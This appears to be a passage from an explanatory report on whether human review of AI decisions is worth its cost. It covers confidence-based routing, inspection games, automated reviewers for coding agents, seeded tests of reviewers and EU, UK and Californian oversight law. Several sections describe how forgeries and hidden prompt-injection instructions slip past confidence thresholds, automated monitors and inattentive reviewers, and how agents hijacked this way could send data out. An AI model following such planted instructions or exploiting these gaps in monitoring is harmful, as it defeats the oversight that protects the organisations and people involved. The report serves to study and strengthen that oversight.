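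The formula also includes only time, not other kinds of harm. That makes sense when an agent puts the wrong item in a shopping cart, since it can replace the item, but not when it sends a payment to a stranger. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could include mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

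Another way to save time is to let the AI decide the cases it is sure about and send the rest to people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) worked out in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* how sure the AI should be before it decides a case alone.

In their method, the AI estimates the probability x that a statement is true. The estimate has to be calibrated, meaning that of all the statements to which the AI gives 80%, 80% really are true. An AI that decides alone will then be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. V(x) is the share of cases that people get right when they see the AI's estimate. The AI should decide alone whenever:

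max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

To measure V(x), the researchers paid 1,501 people online to judge 30 factual statements each, with estimates from GPT-4o. Participants could search the web and earned a bonus for correct answers. When the AI was completely unsure (x = 0.5), people were right 62% of the time. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, the AI did better alone. People often overruled it when they shouldn't have, mainly because they were too confident in their own information.

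A second experiment tested several ways of dividing the work. The table shows the average human time per case, including cases that no person saw.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per case |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48.3 s |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 44.6 s |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 0 s |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% | 16.0 s |
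| AI if confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% | 20.0 s |

Dividing the cases by confidence was more accurate than having people decide every case with the AI's help, and it saved about 24.5 seconds of human time per case. Showing people the estimate in the remaining cases added almost nothing.

Human review adds less accuracy when the model is better. The researchers later did the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, which got 86.4% of the statements right by itself with web search. The best split between the model and people would still send 13.9% of cases to people, but would improve accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. That is roughly 35 reviews for each additional correct answer, or about $104 at $3 per review. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much a wrong answer costs.

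These results come from statements that were not chosen to fool the AI. If an insurer used the same rule, a forgery that made the model very confident would never reach a human reviewer.

Suppose the model is at least 98% confident about 9,000 of the 10,000 claims, and the reviewer sees only the other 1,000. If all ten successful forgeries are among the 9,000, the reviewer will catch none of them. A random selection of 1,000 claims would contain one of the ten on average. So for this kind of fraud, choosing claims by the model's uncertainty is worse than choosing them at random.

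The insurer might not notice the problem, because ten wrong answers among 9,000 lower the confident group's accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a designer can recalibrate the AI when the mix of cases shifts slowly. But a fraudster can change the mix overnight, and recalibration also requires finding out which claims were forged.

Confidence can still be a good guide to honest mistakes. But an organisation that uses it to reduce routine reviews should also check some high-confidence cases, chosen in a way the sender can't influence.

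### Sorting by stakes and reversibility

The amount claimed is harder to fake than confidence, because a fraudster who wants $20,000 has to ask for $20,000. With a 40% catch rate and the other figures from the first example, a review saves more than it costs, on average, when the possible loss is above $10,000. The insurer could review every claim above that amount and pay most of the smaller ones automatically. Someone who learns of the limit will ask for $9,900 instead, perhaps several times, so the smaller claims need some checks too.

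It also matters whether the organisation can undo the damage. Suppose a harmful change to a database costs $20,000 if it stays in place and $200 if somebody notices in time and restores a backup. If people notice 95% of such changes, the average loss is:

0.95 × $200 + 0.05 × $20,000 = $1,190

With the earlier costs and base rate, even a perfect reviewer wouldn't be worth paying for. If people notice only half of the changes, the average loss is $10,100, and a reviewer with a 40% catch rate just about breaks even. Backups therefore replace review only for damage that somebody will notice, and attackers will usually try to hide the damage.

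Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 actions that agents took through its public interface for developers. Only 0.8% of these actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, so human involvement isn't necessarily greatest where mistakes would be hardest to find.

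Claude classified these actions, often without seeing what happened before or after them. This matters because a reversible step can prepare an irreversible one. In the earlier supplier invoice example, creating report.csv was easy to undo by deleting it, until the agent sent the file to the auditor.

Some developers already sort their agents' work like this. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who lets an automated check supervise most of his work but approves each action himself when Claude is changing live infrastructure. An engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro reads Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health has set the check not to approve emails or Slack messages. Anthropic chose to publish these customer stories, so they don't show how common such practices are.

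Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, applied the same principle to its automated check by instructing it to be more lenient when less is at stake (Gomes and McPeak, *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*). The check can also read a script before deciding whether the agent may run it.

An organisation can also reduce L directly by limiting what an agent can damage. A sandbox confines the agent to certain folders and approved internet addresses. If a hidden instruction takes over the agent, it still can't read the user's passwords or send them to an unknown server, even if no one is paying attention. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing also reduced approval prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

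Sandboxes also have weaknesses. Anthropic says it has put most of its engineering effort into this kind of containment, and that many of its most surprising security failures involved it. A sandbox also can't help if the agent needs to be able to take the harmful action, such as paying an invoice.

### Random checks and the incentive to cheat

The analysis so far treats the share of manipulated items as fixed, but people may cheat less if they expect to get caught. Game theorists study this with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may break the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys these models, including ones in which that person manipulates the data to hide what they did.

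Suppose a fraudster has a forgery that the model always accepts. The fraudster gains G if it gets through and loses P if a reviewer catches it. The organisation inspects a random share q of its items, and the reviewer catches a share h of the forgeries they see. The fraudster can expect to earn:

(1 − q × h) × G − q × h × P

This is negative, and cheating doesn't pay, when:

q × h > G / (G + P)

If G is $1,000 and P is $9,000, the chance of getting caught has to be above 10%. A reviewer with a 40% catch rate would have to inspect just over a quarter of the items. With a 13.6% catch rate, the reviewer would have to inspect about 74% of them, and with an 8% catch rate, inspecting everything wouldn't be enough.

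In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) apply similar reasoning to welfare benefits and loans. One example is a US programme that pays only people who report less than $2,000 in countable assets, where verifying every application would be expensive. They assume that an audit always discovers a lie. For an applicant to gain nothing by lying, the chance of an audit must equal the payment divided by the total penalty, which includes returning the payment.

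They also give examples of real penalties. China fines unlicensed exporters between five and ten times their illicit turnover. If an exporter stands to gain that turnover, auditing between a tenth and a fifth of exports would be enough. Virginia charges drivers who evade a toll the toll plus up to $100, so for a $5 toll it would need to catch about one evader in 20.

When fraudsters stand to gain more, deterring them takes more checking unless the penalty rises too. If the penalty stays at $9,000, a fraudster who could gain $20,000 must face at least a 69% chance of getting caught. A reviewer who catches 40% of the fraudulent claims they read can't provide that even by reading every claim. Random checks work best when the possible gain is small and the penalty is large.

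They don't deter anonymous attackers. Someone who hides instructions on a web page, or applies under a false identity, usually loses nothing when a reviewer spots the attempt. P is then zero and G / (G + P) is 1, so the organisation would have to catch every forgery to make cheating pointless. If reviewers inspect a quarter of items and catch 40% of the forgeries they inspect, 90% of attempts get past them, and attackers can try again after each failure. If each attempt costs $1 and could earn $1,000, the chance of getting caught would have to be 99.9% to deter them.

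Random checks help against such attackers only by catching forgeries. Verifying who sent a file can help even if it reveals nothing about the file, because the sender then has something to lose.

Announcing an inspection rate and sticking to it also helps, while keeping secret which items will be inspected. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) analyses an inspector who has a limited number of inspections and commits to a random schedule. In this model, the party being inspected obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. If an insurer reviews only the first 100 claims each day, fraudsters have a reason to file later in the day.

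Without such a commitment, raising the penalty may leave the amount of cheating unchanged. If the organisation inspects only when it expects to save money, a heavier penalty makes it inspect less, because fewer inspections are now enough to discourage cheating. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds this "paradox of penalties" in a model where one player solves a task and another audits the result.

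The insurance example shows why. With a 40% catch rate, a review breaks even when 0.05% of claims are forgeries that have fooled the model. The insurer reviews more claims when the rate is above 0.05%, so fraudsters back off, and it cuts back when the rate is below that, so they return. The break-even calculation doesn't include the penalty. An insurer that wants a lower rate has to keep reviewing even when the reviews no longer seem to pay for themselves.

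Because q and h are multiplied together, a better reviewer can make up for fewer inspections. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 data-protection controls and detects 80% of the faults in those. The chance of finding a particular fault is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% in one audit and 69% over three. The book concludes that better detection and better targeting matter more than additional auditors. But in the formula, detecting every fault in 8 controls gives the same 40% chance as detecting 80% of the faults in 10. The argument for better detection is that an automated check may be cheaper than another auditor.

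The three-audit figure also assumes that the audits' misses are independent, which, as with two reviewers, may not be true.

### What fewer approvals save

Most figures on how much time people save with fewer approvals come from companies that sell coding agents.

| Source | Reported change |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, sandbox | 84% fewer approval prompts |
| Anthropic, automated check | About 25% more proposed code changes per user |
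| Vorwerck (Anthropic) | Claude works 9 times longer between interruptions |
| OpenAI | About 200 times fewer stops for human approval |
| Gomes and McPeak (Cursor) | About 7% of chats interrupted at least once |

The OpenAI figure comes from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), which illustrates it with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. An automated reviewer looked at the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user in three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720.

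The reviewer also rejected 90.3% of artificial test cases in which the agent went too far, and 99.3% of those involving certain kinds of prompt injection. But Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security, because testers found ways to mislead it.

Cursor's numbers are harder to interpret. Gomes and McPeak say its check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that some large customers previously had about 40% of actions blocked. The check reviews only actions that other rules haven't already allowed, so the two percentages may cover different kinds of actions.

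The 25% increase is the only figure in the table that measures output. Anthropic found it among people who had adopted auto mode, who may already have been more productive or may have split their work into smaller changes. More code changes also mean more code to review later.

The other figures count interruptions, not hours. Participants in Yan's experiment took about eight seconds per approval. At that speed, 720 approvals would take 1.6 hours. The larger saving may be that the agent keeps working while its user is at lunch or asleep. One of the Nuro engineer's agents worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three code changes ready in the morning.

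People can approve fewer actions and still supervise. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching for trouble instead of approving each step, though the most common reason Anthropic gave for interruptions was to correct Claude or provide missing technical information, rather than to stop it from doing something dangerous.

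Each approval takes a developer eight seconds, which costs 20 cents at $90 an hour. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous, people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, and nothing else is checking, and ignore false alarms. By the break-even formula, each approval is then worth its cost if a dangerous command would do more than about $15,000 of damage.

If an automated check stops 89% of dangerous commands and people catch 5% of the rest, human review is worth its cost only when the damage exceeds about $364,000. That threshold would fall to about $2,900 if all the dangerous commands were among the 0.8% of actions that can't be undone, and people reviewed only those actions. The lower figure doesn't assume that people read more carefully when they see fewer prompts.

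## How can an organisation measure what its reviewers catch?

Whether human review is worth doing depends heavily on the share of manipulated inputs that reviewers catch, but organisations usually log only how often reviewers approve items and how long they take.

### Why approval rates and review times aren't enough

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. The EDPS cites an external audit that found officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases. As with the high approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, that figure alone doesn't show whether people are checking.

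Suppose VioGén is wrong in 5% of cases. Officers who overrule it in exactly those cases will agree with it 95% of the time. So will officers who overrule it in a random 5% of cases, but they will correct only about one in 20 of its errors.

Counting the forgeries that reviewers stop isn't much better, because the count leaves out the ones they miss. If an insurer's staff stop 12 forged claims a month, that could be 12 of 15 or 12 of 120. If they stop 24 the next month, they may have become more careful, or fraudsters may have sent twice as many.

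An organisation can use review times to spot obvious problems, such as a reviewer spending three seconds on a 12-page file. But longer reviews aren't necessarily more accurate. In the experiment with fake claim photos, people's slowest answers were less accurate than their fastest.

To measure the catch rate, an organisation has to know which items were bad. The simplest way is to plant some.

### How to run a seeded test

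In a seeded test, an organisation slips a known bad item into a reviewer's normal work and records whether the reviewer catches it. Hopkins argues that anyone who relies on human review should know whether reviewers can "catch realistic failures under the conditions in which they work". An insurer could test this in five steps.

1. **Choose realistic items.** The insurer makes several kinds of manipulated claim, such as forged photos and inflated repair bills. It runs them through its AI model and keeps the ones the model accepts, because those are the ones a reviewer would have to catch. It also picks some claims that it has verified as genuine.
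2. **Insert them blind.** The claims enter the queue at random times, with ordinary names and claim numbers. Neither the reviewers nor their supervisors know which claims are tests.
3. **Make sure they can't take effect.** The payment software refuses to pay any claim on a list that reviewers can't see. Somebody has to check that this works before the test begins. The insurer also needs to stop a successful catch from causing trouble, such as a fraud report about a customer who doesn't exist.
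4. **Record catches and false alarms.** The insurer records each decision and the reason for it. A reviewer who returns a forged claim because of a missing signature hasn't noticed the forgery. The verified claims supply the false alarm rate.
5. **Feed the results back.** Reviewers learn what they missed and how they could have spotted it. If almost everyone misses the same item, the people who design the review screen need to know too.

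The last step can fail even when the others go well. In 2015 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, set up a process to fix weaknesses that its tests had exposed. By September 2018 the process had formally resolved none of the nine weaknesses that TSA inspectors had submitted, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019). CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that in 2025 the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, restricted a key finding from a later round of tests to 13 people. That group did not include TSA's leaders, who would have had to fix the problem.

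### How many tests are enough?

If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted items, the best estimate of their catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of catch rates reasonably compatible with that result, is about 68% to 99%. A reviewer whose true catch rate was at the lower limit would catch 18 or more items only 2.5% of the time, and one at the upper limit would catch 18 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

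A common shortcut for calculating the interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the measured catch rate and n is the number of tests. If reviewers catch 18 of 20, the shortcut gives a range of 77% to 103%. A catch rate can't exceed 100%, so the exact method is needed when n is small.

| Items caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |
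| 40 of 100 | 40% | 30% to 50% |
| 14 of 100 | 14% | 8% to 22% |

In the earlier insurance example, review broke even at a catch rate of 20%. If reviewers caught 40 of 100 planted claims, the insurer could be confident that review was worth its cost. If they caught 14, review probably wouldn't be worth its cost, though the confidence interval would still include 20%. At $3 per review, the 100 tests would cost $300 plus the work of making the forgeries.

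A reviewer who catches all 30 bad items in a test may still miss about 10% of bad items in general. If a reviewer misses a share x of bad items, the chance of missing none in n tests is (1 − x)ⁿ, which is 5% for a miss rate of 9.5% and 30 tests. After a perfect score, the upper limit on the miss rate, at 95% confidence, is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 tests without a miss.

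The same calculation applies when reviewers catch nothing. For GAO's *Facility Security* (2026), undercover investigators carried a prohibited weapon into 30 medical facilities for US veterans, and staff didn't detect it at any of them. In a random sample, that result would be compatible with a catch rate of up to about 10%. But GAO didn't choose the facilities at random, and only two of the 30 had metal detectors, so most staff had little chance of finding a hidden weapon. Staff had less excuse in a second test, when in 25 of 26 attempts they didn't confront an investigator who was drinking in plain view from a bottle labelled vodka.

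These intervals also assume the tests are independent. An insurer that shows the same five forgeries to 20 reviewers gets 100 results but learns little about how they would handle a sixth forgery.

### Projected threat images at airports

Airports have used seeded tests for many years. Their X-ray software occasionally adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it had added the item. If it had, the screener checks the image again with the item removed. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag. A missed test does no harm because the weapon was never in the bag. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends this technique as a model for keeping people alert when they oversee automated decisions.

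Projected images are useful only if the scores reflect how well screeners find real weapons. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues checked this in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, with four years of data from a European airport. The software had tested 728 screeners 1,199,838 times, using 2.9% of bag images. Auditors had also tested the screeners covertly by trying to get prohibited items past them. In 1,184 covert tests of baggage X-rays, screeners caught 79% of the items.

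Screeners who did well on the projected images also tended to do well in the covert tests, so the projected-image scores do reflect some real skill at detecting threats. But screeners scored higher on the projected images than in the covert tests, and Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90% on projected images shouldn't be expected to catch 90% of real threats.

The researchers also had no false alarm rate, because the software only counted how many ordinary images screeners rejected. Many of those bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. A screener with a high score might therefore have been good at spotting threats, or might just have rejected a lot of bags. Some systems solve this by inserting complete bag images, including ones known to be harmless.

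Comparing individual screeners takes many tests. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. If a test has reliability r₁, making it k times as long gives a reliability of:

r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory training. Reaching 0.8 required 1.71 times as many images, or 159 per screener. By the last half-year it required 324, because almost all screeners were doing so well that their scores barely differed.

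Few office reviewers could take that many tests. If a claims handler reviews 50 claims a day and 1% of them are planted, 100 tests take 200 working days. Most organisations will be able to measure a team's catch rate much sooner than they can rank its members.

### Covert tests and how they leak

The best-known covert tests had much worse results than the European airport's. In 2015, American screeners missed weapons or explosives in 67 of 70 trials, according to Fortune (2015), which cites ABC News. In one trial, an undercover agent set off a metal detector, but the officer who patted him down didn't find the fake explosive taped to his back. Two years later, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cited an anonymous source who said that screeners, equipment or procedures had failed more than half the time, and that 80% was "in the ballpark".

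Both figures come from press reports, because the government keeps the official results secret. They also cover body searches and faulty equipment, while the 79% covers only baggage X-rays. The testers may have used harder items too. At the European airport, the odds of a catch were about 88% lower in the most complex covert tests than in the simplest, so a catch rate is hard to interpret without a description of what the reviewers had to catch.

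A catch rate also means little if the reviewers knew about the test. GAO compared tests that local airport staff ran on their own checkpoints with tests that headquarters teams ran using the same scenarios. The local tests produced higher catch rates, and the gap was larger than TSA's standard allowed. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. A screener at another airport said officers often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag.

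Another TSA office was more careful. It told the airport's security director only just before testing began, tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, before word could spread. It also excluded results from officers who had already faced the same item.

### What phishing tests measure

Many employers test their staff with simulated phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to get people to click a harmful link or give away a password. Anyone who clicks usually sees a short training page.

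The results of a phishing test depend on the email at least as much as on the staff. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied more than 19,500 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation, who received ten different emails over eight months. 1.8% clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. An employer who sent the first email before a training course and the second afterwards would conclude that the course had made staff more likely to click, even if it had no effect.

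Ho and colleagues avoided this by randomly assigning employees to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group that saw only an error message. On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. More than half of the training sessions lasted under ten seconds. By the end of the study, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once, so a good result on one test did not guarantee a good result on the next.

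Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested 12,511 employees of a financial technology firm and found no significant effect from either a lecture or a lecture with exercises. Their control group had 462 people, which gives a margin of error of nearly three points at a click rate of around 10%, so they could have missed an improvement as small as the one at the healthcare organisation. They also rated each email's difficulty on a published scale, and clicks rose from 7.0% for easy emails to 15.0% for hard ones. An organisation tracking its catch rate over time needs to rate its tests in a similar way to keep their difficulty about the same.

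The training may have mattered less than the reminder that phishing exists. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that people who received training did no better than people who only got emails warning them of consequences if they failed again.

At an American university, staff clicked on a simulated phishing email 20.0% of the time if they had clicked on the previous one, compared with 9.3% if they hadn't. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* that a click and the training page that followed it made the next click 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely. They conclude that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between people. If that is also true of reviewers, selecting good ones may prevent more misses than correcting reviewers after each miss.

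Phishing tests also show that a catch rate depends on what counts as a catch. The university's staff clicked on 12.5% of the emails and reported 5.6%. The catch rate is 87.5% if not clicking counts as a catch, but only 5.6% if the email has to be reported. The higher figure includes many people who never opened the email. Seeded tests of reviewers are easier to interpret, because a reviewer has to accept or refuse each item.

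Feedback may also help reviewers more than it helps email users, who have other work to do. It seems to have helped the programmers who checked an AI agent's code.

### Objections to seeded tests

Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests. For *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners examine 600 images from an airport's system, with and without the added threat. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an unnatural angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to spot. The researchers estimate that the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8% without this flaw. TSA's reused bag suggests that clues outside the item can be a bigger problem. An insurer could build its tests from real claims with ordinary customer histories, replace them regularly, and ask reviewers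 afterwards whether they had guessed that they were being tested.

Planting bad items also makes them less rare, and people miss more of what they rarely see. If 0.1% of claims are forged and the insurer plants another 1%, its reviewers will encounter 11 times as many bad claims as before. If the insurer runs tests for only one month a year, the catch rate it measures will be too high for the other eleven. Continuous testing gives a less misleading rate because reviewers work under the same conditions all year. Airports project threat images partly to keep screeners alert.

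However, screeners who only ever see projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the software tells them it added nothing. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend frequent covert tests as well. An insurer could wait until somebody has investigated a suspicious claim before revealing whether it was a test.

An organisation can only test its reviewers with manipulations it has thought of. One of TSA's testing offices chose its scenarios mainly by professional judgement and didn't use the agency's formal risk assessments, so GAO doubted that it was testing the most likely threats. Better information about threats would help, and so would hiring outsiders to invent new forgeries. The organisation should also measure catch rates separately for each kind of manipulation, because a fraudster will choose the kind that reviewers miss most often. If reviewers catch 90% of forged photos, that doesn't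 show how often they catch hidden text. Even with these improvements, no set of tests can measure the catch rate for a method nobody has discovered yet.

Finally, staff may feel that their employer is trying to trap them. Ho and colleagues cite research linking phishing tests to stress and fatigue, but also interviews in which employees welcomed the chance to practise. The healthcare employees knew that tests would happen, but not when, and their employer assured them that the results wouldn't affect their jobs. The same approach seems sensible for reviewers, because a manager who disciplines someone for catching 15 of 20 when a colleague caught 18 may be punishing bad luck. Reviewers who are penalised only for misses can also protect themselves by stopping every claim that looks slightly unusual.

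## What does the law ask of human reviewers?

European law requires human oversight of some AI systems, but it doesn't set a minimum catch rate for reviewers or expressly require anyone to measure their catch rate. The EU's 2024 AI Act covers how companies design and staff the oversight of AI systems that could seriously harm people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone.

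### What overseers must be able to do

The AI Act's rules on oversight apply only to high-risk systems. These are either safety-related parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, education and credit scoring. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites an official estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A program that filters résumés would normally count as high-risk, but a program that settles small claims for spoiled food would not, nor would most coding agents.

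The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text on human oversight. The provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people whom the deployer, the organisation using the system, assigns to this task must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
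- remain aware that they may rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

This list suits malfunctions better than manipulation. If a résumé contains a hidden instruction to praise the applicant, the system may produce a high score and a fluent summary that both look normal. The recruiter can override the score but has no reason to. A screen that highlighted hidden text would help, and a provider could reasonably treat it as part of the duty, but Article 14 doesn't mention it. The article's purpose is also to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so fraud that only costs a company money is largely outside it.

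Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two-person verification disproportionate, although a wrong match in these fields can lead to someone being detained.

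The word "separately" suggests that the two people should work independently, but Article 14 doesn't specify whether the second is allowed to see the first one's decision. Both may also have to judge the same altered photo beside the same software match.

### Technical protection against manipulated inputs

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to change their use, output or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, technical measures must prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err. A separate paragraph covers ordinary errors and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes adversarial causes of unintended outputs from non-adversarial ones, such as a shift in the data.

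Because both articles apply, a provider can't meet its duty to resist manipulation just by putting a person at the end of the pipeline. Article 14 emphasises risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. In the résumé example, the provider should therefore try to remove or flag hidden instructions before the model reads them, and the recruiter should deal with any that the provider misses. The evidence supports this order, since a reviewer can't catch text that their screen doesn't show.

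Article 15 may not cover every manipulated input. A hidden instruction is clearly designed to make the model err, but a forged payslip is a harder case because the model may read the false figure correctly. It's also unclear whether failing to check a payslip with the employer counts as a vulnerability in the system.

The provider's instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Neither article requires a similar figure for reviewers. An employer could therefore learn from the instructions that a résumé filter is 95% accurate, but not how often recruiters notice its errors.

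### When the high-risk rules start

These rules do not apply yet. The original start date was 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, therefore set two later dates, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms:

- **2 December 2027** for systems with a listed sensitive use, such as hiring;
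- **2 August 2028** for systems in regulated products.

Many existing systems will remain exempt after that. The rules will apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Until then, the provider can keep selling it. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A hiring tool whose provider regularly replaces the underlying AI model might lose its exemption, depending on what counts as a significant change.

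The amendment also softened companies' general duty to teach staff about AI, from ensuring that staff are AI-literate to taking measures that support AI literacy. This may make little difference to how often reviewers catch manipulated inputs, because there is little evidence that such training helps.

### When a person's decision still counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a refused loan does. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on consent. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

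The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the rule simply by having an employee click "confirm". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that harder, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the test is whether the automated result was decisive for the final decision, even if the person responsible had the power to decide otherwise. If a bank employee has full authority over loans but refuses almost everyone with a low score, the score itself may count as the automated decision.

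Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could follow the AI Act's rules on oversight and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. The EDPS doesn't offer a legal interpretation, but it similarly advises organisations to presume that a process is automated if staff rely heavily on the system's recommendations.

This suggests that human involvement is more than a formality only if the reviewer's own assessment can change the result in practice. But it is still unclear how much assessment the GDPR requires, and Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision.

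Regulators have an easier case when no human reviewed the decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered the years 2018 to 2022. Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that no human reviewed the deactivations and that Uber has appealed. The case shows that a company can be fined heavily for having no human review, but it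 doesn't establish how thorough a review must be.

Human review could have protected Uber's drivers from false alarms. Article 22 is much less likely to lead a company to catch more forgeries, because a fraudster whose forged claim succeeds has no reason to complain.

### Britain and California

Britain relaxed its version of the GDPR through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO, the British data protection regulator, describing a shift from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Companies can now let software decide alone in more situations, but they must still tell people about significant decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and offer human intervention.

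British law treats a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". For law enforcement, the section of the Data Protection Act headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) requires anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict something about a person. That wording has been fully in force since February 2026.

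Organisations seem to need more help than this definition gives them. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that they implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. In March the ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on how to tell which decisions the rules cover. On 13 November, its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. According to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026), the ICO also asked for evidence about AI agents, including their security and record-keeping, to help it write a statutory code.

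The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but California regulates technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions in areas such as lending, housing and employment. Its privacy agency finalised the regulations in 2025 and gave businesses already using such technology until January 2027 to comply. Review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

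California's second condition is the most useful against manipulation because it requires the reviewer to look at more than the AI's answer. Someone who approves a loan after reading only an AI summary probably wouldn't meet it. But a reviewer can meet all three conditions and still miss most forgeries.

### Who has to counter automation bias?

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 of the AI Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only automation bias, and it places the duty to address it on the provider, which controls only some of its causes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer handles and what training they get.

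Laux and Ruschemeier argue that providers can't meet the duty just by displaying a notice about automation bias, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Such a notice may also help no more than the "verify" reminders did in Skitka's flight simulator.

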